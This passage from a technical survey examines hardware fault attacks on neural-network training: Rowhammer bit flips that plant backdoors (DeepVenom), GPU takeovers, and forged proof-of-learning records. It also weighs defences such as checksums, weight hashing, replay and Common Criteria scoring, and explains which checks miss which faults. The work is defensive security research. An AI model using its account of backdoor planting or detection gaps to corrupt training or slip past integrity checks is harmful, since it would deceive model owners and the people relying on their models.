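The last two columns follow from ratios given in the paper. Single bit flips understated the danger because each one corrupted only one number in the output of a matrix multiplication. GPUs run calculations in groups of 32, and a fault in the logic that controls a group can corrupt all 32 results. The mixture therefore included faults that replaced a whole group's results with random values or zeros.

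To save time, the researchers injected faults only on images for which the beam had already caused a serious error. This may have raised the injected figures, which makes the close match between the mixture and the beam less convincing. The comparison between single flips and the mixture is fairer because both used the same images.

Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, combined a beam with injection. They first used the beam to measure which errors each type of instruction produces, then injected those errors into whole programs. Their estimate of how often a program gives a silently wrong result is

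rate = s × Σₙ fₙ × (Σₘ rₙₘ × qₙₘ),

where fₙ is the share of the program's instructions that are of type n, rₙₘ is the rate at which radiation causes error pattern m in that type, and qₙₘ is the probability that this error changes the program's output. The factor s is the number of instructions the GPU issues per clock cycle.

For the four programs they also tested in the beam, the estimates fell within the measurement uncertainty. Using only half of the method gave misleading results. When they assumed that every instruction error would reach the output, they overestimated the rate more than tenfold for six programs. When they skipped the beam data and injected mostly single bit flips, two of the five programs that appeared most vulnerable changed. In the beam, the errors they traced to the arithmetic of floating-point multiply-add instructions, which perform most of a neural network's computation,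 always changed at least two bits.

*LLM-PRISM* applies a similar idea to training. It simulated defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 error patterns. A defect in a matrix-multiplication unit corrupted small patches of the output, always at the same bit position, while a defect in a cache corrupted a whole row. The study then reproduced such patterns in the tensors of 7,664 training runs, which took about 11,500 GPU-hours.

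The level of injection can also reverse a conclusion about a defence. *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack* (Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, 2021) compared detailed simulations of Arm processors with faster methods that inject faults into the software. The faster methods indicated that a software defence reduced vulnerability by a factor of up to 3.8, but in the detailed simulations the protected programs were up to 30 per cent more vulnerable than the originals. A defence changes how a program uses the hardware, and therefore which faults reach the program. TrainSDC, the protection for language-model training, has so far passed only tests with tensor-level faults, so it might perform differently on faulty hardware.

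These problems mainly affect faults in calculations. Rowhammer changes a stored bit, and a program that changes the same bit in a weight has the same effect on training. For the laboratory's question, a tensor-level campaign can therefore accurately reproduce the consequences of a flip. It cannot show whether the attacker could cause that flip, so the limits on weak cells have to come from measurements of real memory.

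### Reference runs and ordinary variation

To isolate the effect of a fault, researchers need a reference run that is identical in every other respect. Altenbernd and colleagues used the same seed and data order for each faulty run and its reference. When neither run had a fault, both ended with identical weights, so any difference between a faulty run and its reference came from the injection.

A difference in the weights may still be unimportant. In the same study, ten fault-free runs with different seeds ended with an average loss of 4.30 and a spread of 0.006, so an owner already accepts variation of that size. However, the researchers tested the bit positions only on the seed with the best result, and other seeds might have been more or less sensitive to the same faults.

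Xia and colleagues divided both the peak and the final increase in the loss by the largest corresponding difference between any two fault-free runs. A ratio above 1 means the fault raised the loss by more than any two fault-free runs differed. The ratio depends partly on how many fault-free runs they made, because more runs are likely to include a larger difference.

The choice of reference runs can determine whether a fault appears to cause lasting damage. The final losses of Xia and colleagues' fault-free runs differed by less than a tenth of the spread between seeds in Altenbernd and colleagues' study. A fault that raised the final loss by 0.003 would count as lasting damage when compared with the variation in Xia and colleagues' runs, but as normal variation when compared with the spread between seeds. The studies used different models, so the figures are not directly comparable. A campaign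 should report both the variation between repeats of the same run, which helps detect small effects of a fault, and the variation between seeds, which shows whether those effects matter in practice.

### Sorting the outcomes

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues divide outcomes into masked faults (which have no effect on the output), detected errors (such as crashes), and silent data corruption. They call silent corruption tolerable if the network still gives the right answer and critical if it does not. For an attack on training, researchers also need to distinguish damaged models from backdoored ones within the critical class.

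| Outcome | How to recognize it |
|---|---|
| Masked | The final weights are identical to those of the reference run |
| Detected | The program crashes or hangs, the loss becomes NaN, or the hardware reports an error |
| Tolerable | The weights differ, but the model behaves normally with and without the trigger |
| Degraded | Accuracy on ordinary inputs falls by more than the normal variation |
| Backdoored | Accuracy is normal, but inputs with the trigger produce the attacker's chosen output |

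Few faults in training are completely masked, because even a small error can change every later update. When Altenbernd and colleagues compared faults in different matrix multiplications, every faulty run ended with different weights from its reference run, although most had a normal loss. A backdoored model would look just as tolerable until someone tested it with the trigger.

A campaign should also report the number of runs with each outcome, because percentages alone can mislead. In the neutron-beam experiments, 8 per cent of silent errors in YOLOv1, an older network, were critical without ECC and 61 per cent were critical with it. The researchers attribute the increase to ECC removing many harmless errors and leaving the dangerous ones. But ECC reduced the total number of silent errors by only 21 per cent. If it had removed only harmless errors, the critical share would have risen from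 8 to about 10 per cent, so something else must account for most of the increase.

### How many faults to inject

Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, addressed the question of how many random faults a campaign needs. Their formula is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p))).

Here n is the number of injections, N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and p is the expected share of faults that cause the outcome. The value of t depends on the confidence level and is 2.58 for 99 per cent. If p is unknown, 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest sample.

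When N is very large, the formula approaches t²p(1 − p)/e². For 99 per cent confidence and a margin of one percentage point, that is

2.58² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 16,600.

The number of injections required hardly grows with the size of the model. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) calculated that a network with 17 million possible faults requires 16,625 injections and one with 141 million requires 16,639.

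They then checked the method by injecting every possible fault, one at a time, into the weights of the smaller network, a trained ResNet-20. This took 37 days. The random sample was too small to describe individual layers, because only 27 of its 16,625 faults fell in the first layer. With 27 injections, the margin of error can reach 25 percentage points. A sample that covered each layer and bit position separately needed 207,837 injections, but its estimates for the layers were off by 0.08 points on average.

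These researchers tested a finished model, so each injection required only a new set of predictions. In a campaign on training, each injection usually requires a new training run. Runs in *LLM-PRISM* averaged 1.5 GPU-hours, and at that rate 16,600 runs would take about 25,000 GPU-hours. That many runs would be too expensive for a large model, so researchers have to settle for fewer.

If none of n independent trials succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. With a success rate of p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound,

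p ≈ 3/n.

After 16,600 failures, the bound is about 0.018 per cent, or one success in 5,500 attempts. After ten failures, the exact bound is 26 per cent. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. Faults in the same training run are not independent trials, because they all affect the same model.

### Why random faults cannot rule out an attacker

Suppose the laboratory makes 16,600 random single-bit flips in VGG16 and none produces a backdoor. This gives an upper bound of 0.018 per cent on the share of bits that would each plant a backdoor if flipped alone. The network's weights contain roughly 4.4 billion bits, so there could still be about 800,000 such bits, and an attacker needs to find only one.

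Nor would such a campaign be likely to test the bits that a real attack uses. The chance that 16,600 random flips include any of the 19 bits that DeepVenom chose is about

16,600 × 19 / 4.4 billion ≈ 0.007 per cent.

Even flipping one of the 19 bits would probably reveal nothing, because the flips work together. A single flip may raise a neuron's response to the trigger only slightly, which looks like normal variation. To find a combination, the laboratory would have to make several flips in the same run, but there are about 10^166 ways to choose 19 bits from 4.4 billion. Other sets of bits may also work. Even if 10^150 of them did, a random set would succeed only once in about 10^16 attempts. The timing of the flips adds more possibilities.

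The sample-size formula gives an accurate estimate of how often a random fault causes harm, which is the right measure for radiation or ageing chips. An attacker chooses faults deliberately, so this average rate does not limit what they can achieve.

To test for an attack, the laboratory has to search for harmful faults as an attacker would. DeepVenom's gradient-guided search found a set of bit flips that worked while trying only a tiny fraction of the combinations. A campaign's search should have at least the knowledge and computing time of the assumed attacker, adjust the trigger along with the flips, and stay within the limits of real memory.

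A failed search is weak evidence that a model is secure if the search method is poor. A laboratory that tried only TBT and ProFlip on a vision transformer might have concluded that fine-tuning protects the model, even though DeepVenom could plant a backdoor in it.

### Controls

Every backdoor test should include a control that applies the trigger without the faults. DeepVenom's trigger alone achieved part of the attack's success, which would have been attributed to the bit flips without this control. A trigger designed for a model with flipped bits may not be the best one for a clean model, so a stricter control repeats the whole trigger search on the clean model, as Cai and colleagues did for their attack on feature maps.

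The laboratory should also make the same number of random flips in other runs. If random flips worked as well as the chosen ones, the attack would not depend on the choice of bits. The random flips need to resemble the chosen ones in layer, bit position and direction. About 72 per cent of the bits in a 32-bit weight are mantissa bits, and flipping one usually has little effect, so comparison with completely random flips would make almost any attack seem to depend on the choice of bits.

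Negative results are hard to interpret unless the same methods have been tested on an attack known to work. The laboratory could plant a backdoor by data poisoning and check that its tests detect the backdoor. It could also run DeepVenom on one of the models from the original paper. If the laboratory's own search fails on that model, its failure on a new model is only weak evidence that the new model resists the attack.

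Repeating the experiment with several seeds shows whether a result was luck. When DeepVenom's attacker had only 1 per cent of the data, success on the vision transformer varied so much that a single run could have made the attack look either strong or useless. For the same reason, a paper should report all its attempts, not just the best.

If the campaign tests a defence, the simulated attacker should know about the defence and adapt to it. Limiting the range of the weights blocked DeepVenom's original flips on VGG16, but not the flips an attacker chose with the limits in place. Tests with random faults cannot replace tests with an adaptive attacker. Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC by corrupting random values, which suits accidental faults, but an attacker would look for changes that TrainSDC's checks miss. They also left out faults in stored values, on the grounds that memory usually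 has ECC and similar checks, but GPUThor got past ECC on a GPU.

### A scale of evidence from edited tensors to physical faults

Experiments on hardware attacks differ in how much of the attack is real and how much is simulated. The table lists the most simulated experiments first. Some studies appear in more than one row because they include several experiments.

| What the researchers did | Examples | What remains to be shown |
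|---|---|---|
| Edited values in their own training run | FooBaR, DeepBaR, the main feature-map tests, DeepVenom's GPU test | That an attacker could cause these changes in hardware |
| Edited values according to measured or simulated hardware errors | *LLM-PRISM*, the feature-map tests with varied bit positions | That an attacker could cause the errors at the right place and time |
| Caused physical faults outside training | The attacks on finished models by Tol and colleagues, ROBBIN and BridgeHammer; the GPU attacks from GPUHammer to GPUThor | That the faults could change what a model learns |
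| Caused or observed physical faults in training, without a realistic attacker | The undervolted GPU, the cloud provider's faulty machines, the Q-learning microcontroller | That an attacker could control the result without the victim's help |
| Caused physical faults in an unmodified training run, using only the assumed attacker's access | DeepVenom | That others can repeat it, and that it works on GPUs and larger models |

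DeepVenom is the only attack in the last row. Even there, the researchers supplied the victim's machine and ran the victim's program themselves, and some of the reported results may not have involved physical bit flips.

Combining evidence from different rows does not demonstrate a complete attack. GPUThor caused large numbers of bit flips in GPU memory, and DeepVenom's chosen flips worked when researchers made them in software on a GPU, but no one has combined the two.

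The order of the table can be misleading for failed attacks, because a well-designed simulation can provide better evidence that an attack does not work than a failed attempt on real hardware. A physical attack may fail because the memory has too few weak cells, and another machine might have more. If researchers let the attacker edit any 20 bits in software and a strong adversarial search still finds no backdoor, the result does not depend on a particular memory chip.

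## Checking that a training run was computed correctly

A fault-injection campaign estimates what faults could do to a model, but the owner of a real training run needs to find out whether any occurred. Neither normal accuracy nor a normal loss curve rules out faults, as DeepVenom's backdoors and ByteDance's silent errors showed.

Comparing the weights with a fixed fingerprint works only once they have stopped changing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Aegis* (unrelated to ByteDance's AEGIS), a paper on deployed models, that this approach can raise almost no false alarms but needs a trusted program to monitor the model continuously. During training, the owner has to check instead that each step calculated the right weights and that those weights stayed the same until the next step used them.

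### Checksums for matrix multiplication

According to figures that Altenbernd and colleagues cite, matrix multiplications take between 43 and 97 per cent of the running time in language-model workloads. A cheap check for them relies on the identity

1ᵀ(AB) = (1ᵀA)B,

where A and B are matrices and 1ᵀ is a row of ones. Multiplying a matrix by 1ᵀ from the left adds up each of its columns. The identity therefore gives two ways to calculate the column sums of AB, and only one of them uses the finished product.

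Let A hold the inputs, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B hold the weights, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its column sums are (62, 72). The column sums of A are (4, 6), and multiplying them by B gives

(4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72).

If a fault changes the 22 in the product to 30, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the check fails.

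Now suppose a bit flip changes the weight 8 to 16 before the multiplication. The product becomes (19, 38) and (43, 82), with column sums (62, 120). The other calculation uses the same wrong weight and also gives (62, 120). The check passes because the processor multiplied the numbers correctly, even though one of them was wrong.

Computing the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking it takes only about 17 million, plus some additions. The measured overhead is higher than this ratio suggests, probably because the processor also has to move the data. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports an average overhead of 10.5 per cent for checksums that protect attention, in a test with about 16,000 tokens.

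Rounding makes the check less precise. The two calculations round at different points, so their results differ slightly even on healthy hardware, and the program has to tolerate some difference. The standard formula for this tolerance works only in precise number formats. In bfloat16, with matrices of this size, one of the formula's conditions fails by a factor of about 3,000.

In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured the differences instead. Khosla used 20,000 fault-free multiplications of random matrices on one GPU to estimate a threshold that would cause one false alarm per million multiplications, then flipped bits in the finished products.

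| Bit flipped in one number of the product | Flips detected (%) |
|---|---|
| One of the four highest exponent bits | 83 |
| One of the four lowest exponent bits | 69 |
| Sign | 78 |
| One of the four highest mantissa bits | 5 |
| One of the three lowest mantissa bits | 0 |

Overall, the check caught 76 per cent of the exponent flips, short of the 90 per cent target that Khosla had set before collecting data. Flipping up to four of the lowest mantissa bits at once did not help. Lowering the threshold would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. If a training step contained 1,000 multiplications, even one false alarm per million multiplications would interrupt training about once every 1,000 steps.

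Many of the missed errors would be harmless if they happened by accident, since Altenbernd and colleagues found that mantissa flips left the loss within its normal variation. The most extreme errors are also easy to miss. Some flips made the checksum infinite or undefined. Khosla's analysis code at first counted these cases as undetected because the comparison with the threshold returned "false", so a program has to test for such values separately.

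Checksums have done worse on real faulty hardware. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues tried them on 15 faulty machines, using a more precise format, and missed the corruption on 14. Ma and colleagues thought the errors were too small to distinguish from rounding. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the faults lay outside the matrix-multiplication units, where this checksum would not detect them.

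That second possibility matters for deliberate attacks too. Altenbernd and colleagues note that checksums do not extend easily to non-linear operations. FooBaR injects its fault into one of these, the ReLU, after the multiplication has finished, and the next layer then multiplies the false zeros correctly.

### Hashing weights that keep changing

A hash is a short fingerprint of a block of data, and changing even one bit almost certainly changes the hash. To protect weights during training, the program can make a new hash at every step:

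1. The optimizer calculates the new weights, and the program hashes them as it writes them to memory.
2. Before the next forward pass reads the weights, the program hashes them again and compares the two results.
3. It repeats the comparison when the optimizer reads the weights for the next update.
4. If the hashes differ, the program returns to a checkpoint. Otherwise it hashes the updated weights and continues.

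The comparison in step 3 is necessary because a bit in a weight can flip during the forward or backward pass. Without the comparison, the optimizer would update the corrupted weight and the program would hash the result as if it were correct. The optimizer's running averages need the same protection.

This check should catch DeepVenom's bit flips, because they change stored weights between updates. It does not catch errors in the update itself, since the program would hash the wrong result. It also does not protect activations or gradients.

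By a rough estimate, the check would add little time to each training step when batches are large. A model with 1.3 billion weights, plus two running averages for each, takes up about 16 gigabytes in 32-bit format. Reading this data three extra times on a GPU that reads 800 gigabytes a second would take about 0.06 seconds. Altenbernd and colleagues' model of this size needed 11.6 seconds per step, so the extra reading would lengthen each step by about half a per cent. Calculating the hashes would add more time, and the percentage would be higher with small batches because each step is shorter.

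Large runs can also compare hashes between machines. In data-parallel training, each machine processes different examples but holds a full copy of the weights. The copies should be identical after every update, so a flip in one makes its hash differ from the others. Altenbernd and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to compare hashes of both the weights and the optimizer's averages. They object that it misses faults in the forward or backward pass, because the machines average their gradients and every copy then receives the same wrong update.

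### Repeating the calculation

Duplicate execution means doing the same calculation twice and comparing the results. It works for any operation, including non-linear ones, but repeating every step doubles the amount of computation. Some systems therefore repeat only suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues describe one such system, TrainSDC, which responds to a possible error by discarding the gradients collected so far and recalculating them before the weights change.

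Repeating a step on the same machine usually reveals a transient fault, but it can miss a permanent defect or a bit that flipped in a weight before the step first ran.

Replay avoids these problems by using saved checkpoints and a different machine. Suppose the owner has checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 1,100. A second machine loads the earlier checkpoint, trains for 100 steps on the same data in the same order, and compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. A flipped weight, a skipped instruction or a wrong multiplication during those 100 steps would make the results differ, unless it had no effect on the weights. Replay would therefore expose the faults used in both DeepVenom and FooBaR.

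Replay cannot detect poisoned data, because the second machine would train on the same poisoned examples. The owner should therefore hash the dataset before training begins. The owner should also keep the checkpoint hashes on another computer. An attacker who has taken over the training machine, as GPUBreach allows, can switch off any check that runs there but cannot rewrite a record stored elsewhere.

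### Why correct machines give different results

Replay is complicated because two healthy machines often produce different weights from the same training run. Computers round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

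GPUs split long sums among many processing units, and different types of GPU split them differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that repeated training runs with the same software, seed and settings produced identical models on one type of GPU, but different models on different types. An owner with spare GPUs of the same type may therefore be able to replay a run exactly. Someone with other hardware has to tolerate small differences or remove them.

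### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, chose to tolerate them. Their method lets a trainer prove to someone else that it really did the work of training a model. The trainer saves regular checkpoints and records the settings and which examples went into each batch. The verifier replays some of the segments between checkpoints and accepts a segment if

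‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ,

where W holds the trainer's weights at the end of the segment, W′ holds the verifier's, and δ is the tolerance.

The tolerance has to be larger than the normal differences between machines but much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, replaying single steps gave differences of only 0.1 per cent of that distance, but replaying all 78,000 steps from the same starting weights gave 95.5 per cent. Verifiers therefore have to replay short segments. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, as many developers already do, kept the differences well below that distance.

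Software settings that force a fixed order of operations did not solve the problem in these tests. They reduced the whole-run difference to 57 per cent on ResNet-20, with a loss of more than one point of accuracy, but did not achieve a similar reduction on ResNet-50.

A tolerance can also hide an attack. In later tests on ResNet-20, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, set δ to 0.8 per cent of the distance between independent models. That distance was about 71, so δ was about 0.57. A bit flip that raises a weight from 0.02 to 0.32 moves the model by 0.3, and three such flips in different weights move it by

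√(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.52.

All three could pass if the other differences were small enough. Most of DeepVenom's later rounds needed only one or two bit flips. DeepVenom's low fine-tuning learning rates would probably allow a tighter tolerance, because differences grow less when updates are smaller. The verifier could also check the largest change in any single weight, since a jump of 0.3 in one weight should stand out from rounding errors spread over all of them.

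Fang and colleagues exploited the tolerance δ to forge a proof for a stolen model. They drew a straight line from a set of starting weights to the stolen ones, placed fake checkpoints close together along it, and claimed a learning rate near zero. The verifier's replay then hardly moved the weights, and each fake step was smaller than δ, so every segment passed although no training had taken place.

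A second forgery exploited how the verifier chose which segments to check. To save time, Jia and colleagues had the verifier replay only the largest updates in each epoch, because they expected that forged updates would usually be large. Fang and colleagues made five large, genuine updates per epoch and fabricated the rest. The verifier checked only the genuine updates and accepted the proof.

Both forgeries require writing the training record, which a dishonest trainer can do but an outsider flipping bits cannot. Checking only the largest updates would be a mistake against bit flips too, because a few altered weights hardly change the size of an update. To counter the small-step forgery, Fang and colleagues suggest making δ proportional to the size of the update. This stopped all the attacks known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop every attack.

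### Replaying a run exactly

Srivastava and colleagues removed the differences between GPUs' results instead of tolerating them. The trainer and an independent auditor both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which usually makes their results identical. Occasionally, two nearly equal results round in opposite directions, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounded to whole numbers. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a rounding boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

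With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million weights. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Because the weights match exactly, the two sides can compare hashes, without an error tolerance that could mask a flipped bit. If the final hashes differ, a binary search through the checkpoints finds where the runs diverged. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons.

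The prototype increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor. Storing the rounding records is a heavier burden, at 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50, or about 7.5 terabytes over the 100-epoch run. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work, so the method is not yet ready for large language models.

A dishonest trainer could also falsify the rounding records. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let the trainer choose among slightly different versions of a correctly trained model, which would not be enough to plant a chosen backdoor. They acknowledge that the question needs more study.

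Cryptographic proofs would not need a trusted auditor, but they are far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of a simplified VGG-11 on 16 images. Their own method took six seconds per step on the full network.

### How much of a run to replay

Replaying a whole run costs about as much as training the model again, so an owner may prefer to replay a random sample. Suppose the owner replays each segment with probability r and an attack affects m different segments. If replay is exact, the chance of catching the attack is

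1 − (1 − r)^m.

If the owner replays r = 10 per cent of the run, they have a 27 per cent chance of catching an attack on three segments and a 65 per cent chance of catching an attack on ten. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to replay 63 per cent of the run to catch an attack on three segments and 26 per cent to catch an attack on ten.

DeepVenom's schedules had between 3 and 17 rounds of flips. If each round fell in a different segment, replaying 10 per cent of the run would catch the shortest schedule 27 per cent of the time and the longest 83 per cent of the time. The simulated attacks on activations disturb training throughout the run, so almost any replayed segment would reveal them.

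A tolerance lowers these figures. If a replay detects the attack in only half of the affected segments, the chance of catching an attack on ten segments falls from 65 to 40 per cent.

The owner should choose the segments to replay only after the run has finished, so that an attacker cannot avoid them. The owner should also always replay the end of the run, because a backdoor planted there has little time to fade, and if the attack affects only one segment, a 10 per cent sample will miss it nine times out of ten.

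### Scanning the finished model

An owner who kept no checkpoints can only test the finished model. Neural Cleanse is one of the detectors that Cai and colleagues tried on WBP. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the detector treats that pattern as a likely trigger.

This method depends on assumptions about the backdoor. Neural Cleanse missed most of WBP's backdoors, which do not favour a particular class, and other detectors missed the trigger that Hommes and colleagues placed deeper in the network.

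Scanners can also flag an ordinary weakness as a backdoor. For example, DeepVenom's triggers often worked on models without any bit flips, so finding such a pattern in a new model does not show whether someone planted it. Owners can estimate the false-alarm rate by scanning models they have trained and replayed themselves.

A scan that finds no backdoor makes only certain kinds of backdoor less likely, and it provides no information about other damage. An exact replay of training can rule out faults in the segments it covers without guessing the trigger, but only if the owner saved the necessary records during training.

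| Check | Wrong result in a multiplication | Bit flip in a stored weight | Fault in an activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and accuracy | Only if the damage is large | Only if the damage is large | Only if the damage is large |
| Matrix checksum | Most large errors | Missed | Missed |
| Hash of the weights at every step | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Comparison of hashes between replicas | Missed once the machines average their gradients | Caught if the replicas differ | Missed once the machines average their gradients |
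| Repeating each step on the same machine | Caught if the fault is transient | Missed if the flip came first | Caught if the fault is transient |
| Replay with a tolerance | Caught if the weights change enough | Caught if the weights change enough | Caught if the weights change enough |
| Exact replay of the whole run | Caught if it affects the weights | Caught | Caught if it affects the weights |
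| Exact replay of a random 10 per cent | Depends on the number of segments affected | Depends on the number of segments affected | Depends on the number of segments affected |
| Scan of the finished model | Only if it leaves a recognizable backdoor | Only if it leaves a recognizable backdoor | Only if it leaves a recognizable backdoor |

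## When an attack can be called practically infeasible

An owner who cannot replay every training run has to decide which attacks to ignore. Owners usually ignore an attack because they consider it "practically infeasible", but people use that phrase for several different claims.

### Four claims that sound alike

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is impossible | One bit flip in a block protected by ECC cannot change the data that a program reads | A proof or physical argument, and evidence that the hardware meets its assumptions |
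| The attack is infeasible for a stated attacker | A customer who rents a GPU for an hour cannot take over the computer | Failed attempts by people with at least that attacker's resources, and an explanation of what stopped them |
| The attack costs more than another route | Someone who can edit the training data has no reason to flip bits | Estimates of both costs for the same attacker and the same result |
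| No one has demonstrated the attack | No one has published a Rowhammer flip on a GPU with HBM | A search of the literature, with its date |

The last claim is the weakest. Before July 2025, no one had published a Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, but only because no one had found a way to do it.

If an attack is called impractical because an easier one exists, that judgment holds only while the easier one still works. Cai and colleagues designed DeepVenom to target models whose owners have already checked both their data and their pre-trained model, because the usual ways of planting a backdoor then fail. Blocking data poisoning therefore gives an attacker one less reason to avoid bit flips, although it does not make them any easier.

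Even a claim of impossibility depends on its assumptions, and the one about ECC no longer holds when three bits flip.

### The chain an attack must complete

To plant a backdoor through hardware faults, an attacker has to meet six conditions. DeepVenom met all of them on a desktop computer.

| Condition | How DeepVenom met it | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An ordinary program on the victim's machine | Keeping other people's programs off the machine |
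| A usable fault | Rowhammer in DDR3 or DDR4 memory | Memory in which the attacker cannot cause flips that get past ECC |
| The right location | Influencing which memory pages held the weights | Unpredictable memory placement |
| The right time | Rounds of flips spread over the fine-tuning | Moving the job between machines without warning |
| Survival to the final model | Further flips whenever the backdoor faded | Enough clean training after the last flip |
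| No detection | Almost no change in accuracy | Hashing the weights at every step, or replaying the run |

The attack needs all of these conditions, so its chance of success is no higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one. An owner can therefore stop it by blocking a single condition, but only if every method available to the attacker depends on that condition. For example, unpredictable memory placement might stop DeepVenom, but it would not stop someone who had taken over the whole computer and could write to any address.

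It is tempting to go further and multiply the six probabilities. Suppose an analyst estimates that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting access, 20 per cent of causing a usable fault, 10 per cent of hitting the right location, 30 per cent of finding the right time, 30 per cent of making the change last and 50 per cent of avoiding detection. The product is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00045,

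or about one chance in 2,200. This is correct only if the conditions are independent.

On a GPU they are not, because a flip in a page table can give the attacker control of the host. Suppose that one attacker in ten gets access and causes a usable fault, as the first two estimates imply, and that half of these take over the host. They can then write what they like into the last checkpoint, so suppose they meet the other four conditions 80 per cent of the time. The chance of success is at least

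0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04,

nearly 90 times the first answer, although none of the six original estimates has to change. The correct calculation uses the probability of each condition given that the attacker has met the earlier ones, and those are much harder to estimate.

Dependence can also work against the attacker. Extra rounds of flips help a backdoor survive, but they give the owner more chances to notice them. Because the product can be too low or too high, a very small one is no evidence that an attack is infeasible. Looking for one condition that the attacker cannot meet is safer.

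### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Security laboratories have a standard way to describe how hard an attack is. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products, and Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) scores attacks on five factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 for a day or less | 19 for more than six months |
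| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for secrets that only a few people know |
| Access, called the window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for at least a month, or at least 100 samples of the product |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment |

The evaluator adds up the points. A total of 9 or less means an attacker needs only "Basic" attack potential. A total of 10 to 13 means "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and 25 or more "Beyond High".

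The scheme gives very different scores for GPUThor's takeover of a computer through an A6000 with ECC enabled, depending on whether the attack is public. The scores below are illustrative, not official. They are based on the assumptions that the attack took four months to develop, since the paper does not give the time, and that the researchers' code carries out most of the attack once they release it.

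| Factor | Before publication | With released code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 27 (Beyond High) | 8 (Basic) |

The access score stays the same because the attacker still needs about four days on the target card to find its weak cells. Everything else becomes easier. The Next Web reports that the code will become public on 15 November 2026, so a rating made before then may soon be badly outdated.

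The methodology lets an evaluator call a vulnerability "infeasible" in the specific case where something in the product's surroundings prevents any attacker, however capable, from exploiting it. For example, if an attack on a key takes two weeks and the key changes every week, the attacker has no window of opportunity and the evaluator has no score to add up.

The same reasoning can mislead when applied to training, because the attacker can search for weak cells before the run starts. Weak cells tend to stay where they are, so a four-day search of the card the week before can still enable an attack on a six-hour fine-tuning run. The attack window therefore begins when the attacker first gets access to the card.

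### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

A certificate means that evaluators looked for weaknesses in one product, in a described setting, and found none that an attacker of a given strength could exploit. It does not cover stronger attackers. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certification body FMV, explains that an evaluation at the second of the five assurance levels would not consider attacks that require Moderate potential or more. Based on the scores above, such an evaluation would not have considered GPUThor before the attack was published.

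The point values are also conventions. Common Criteria acknowledges that no one has proved them mathematically and that evaluators may need to adjust them for a particular technology. It also warns that weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination, because exploiting one can expose another. Multiplying probabilities has the same problem when the events are not independent.

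Certification bodies have adapted the scheme to some kinds of hardware. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counts access to device samples as a separate factor from the window of opportunity. There appears to be no adaptation for training clusters. Writing one would be difficult because a certified device normally has a fixed design and a clear boundary, while a cluster contains thousands of machines whose drivers, packages and users change during a run. The adaptation would also have to address protecting a calculation that may last for months.

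The five factors are still useful for describing an attacker. A laboratory can test whether "someone with an ordinary account, one week on the card, public tools and no inside knowledge" could carry out an attack, whereas "a sophisticated attacker" is too vague to test.

### What a leakage test certifies

ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) sets side-channel tests for devices and programs that encrypt or sign data with secret keys. The tests check for information about those keys in the module's timing, power use and electromagnetic emissions.

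The first edition, from 2016, relied on one statistical method to test symmetric encryption against an important family of these attacks, as Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, point out. In its common form, the tester records the module's power use many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs, then calculates

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

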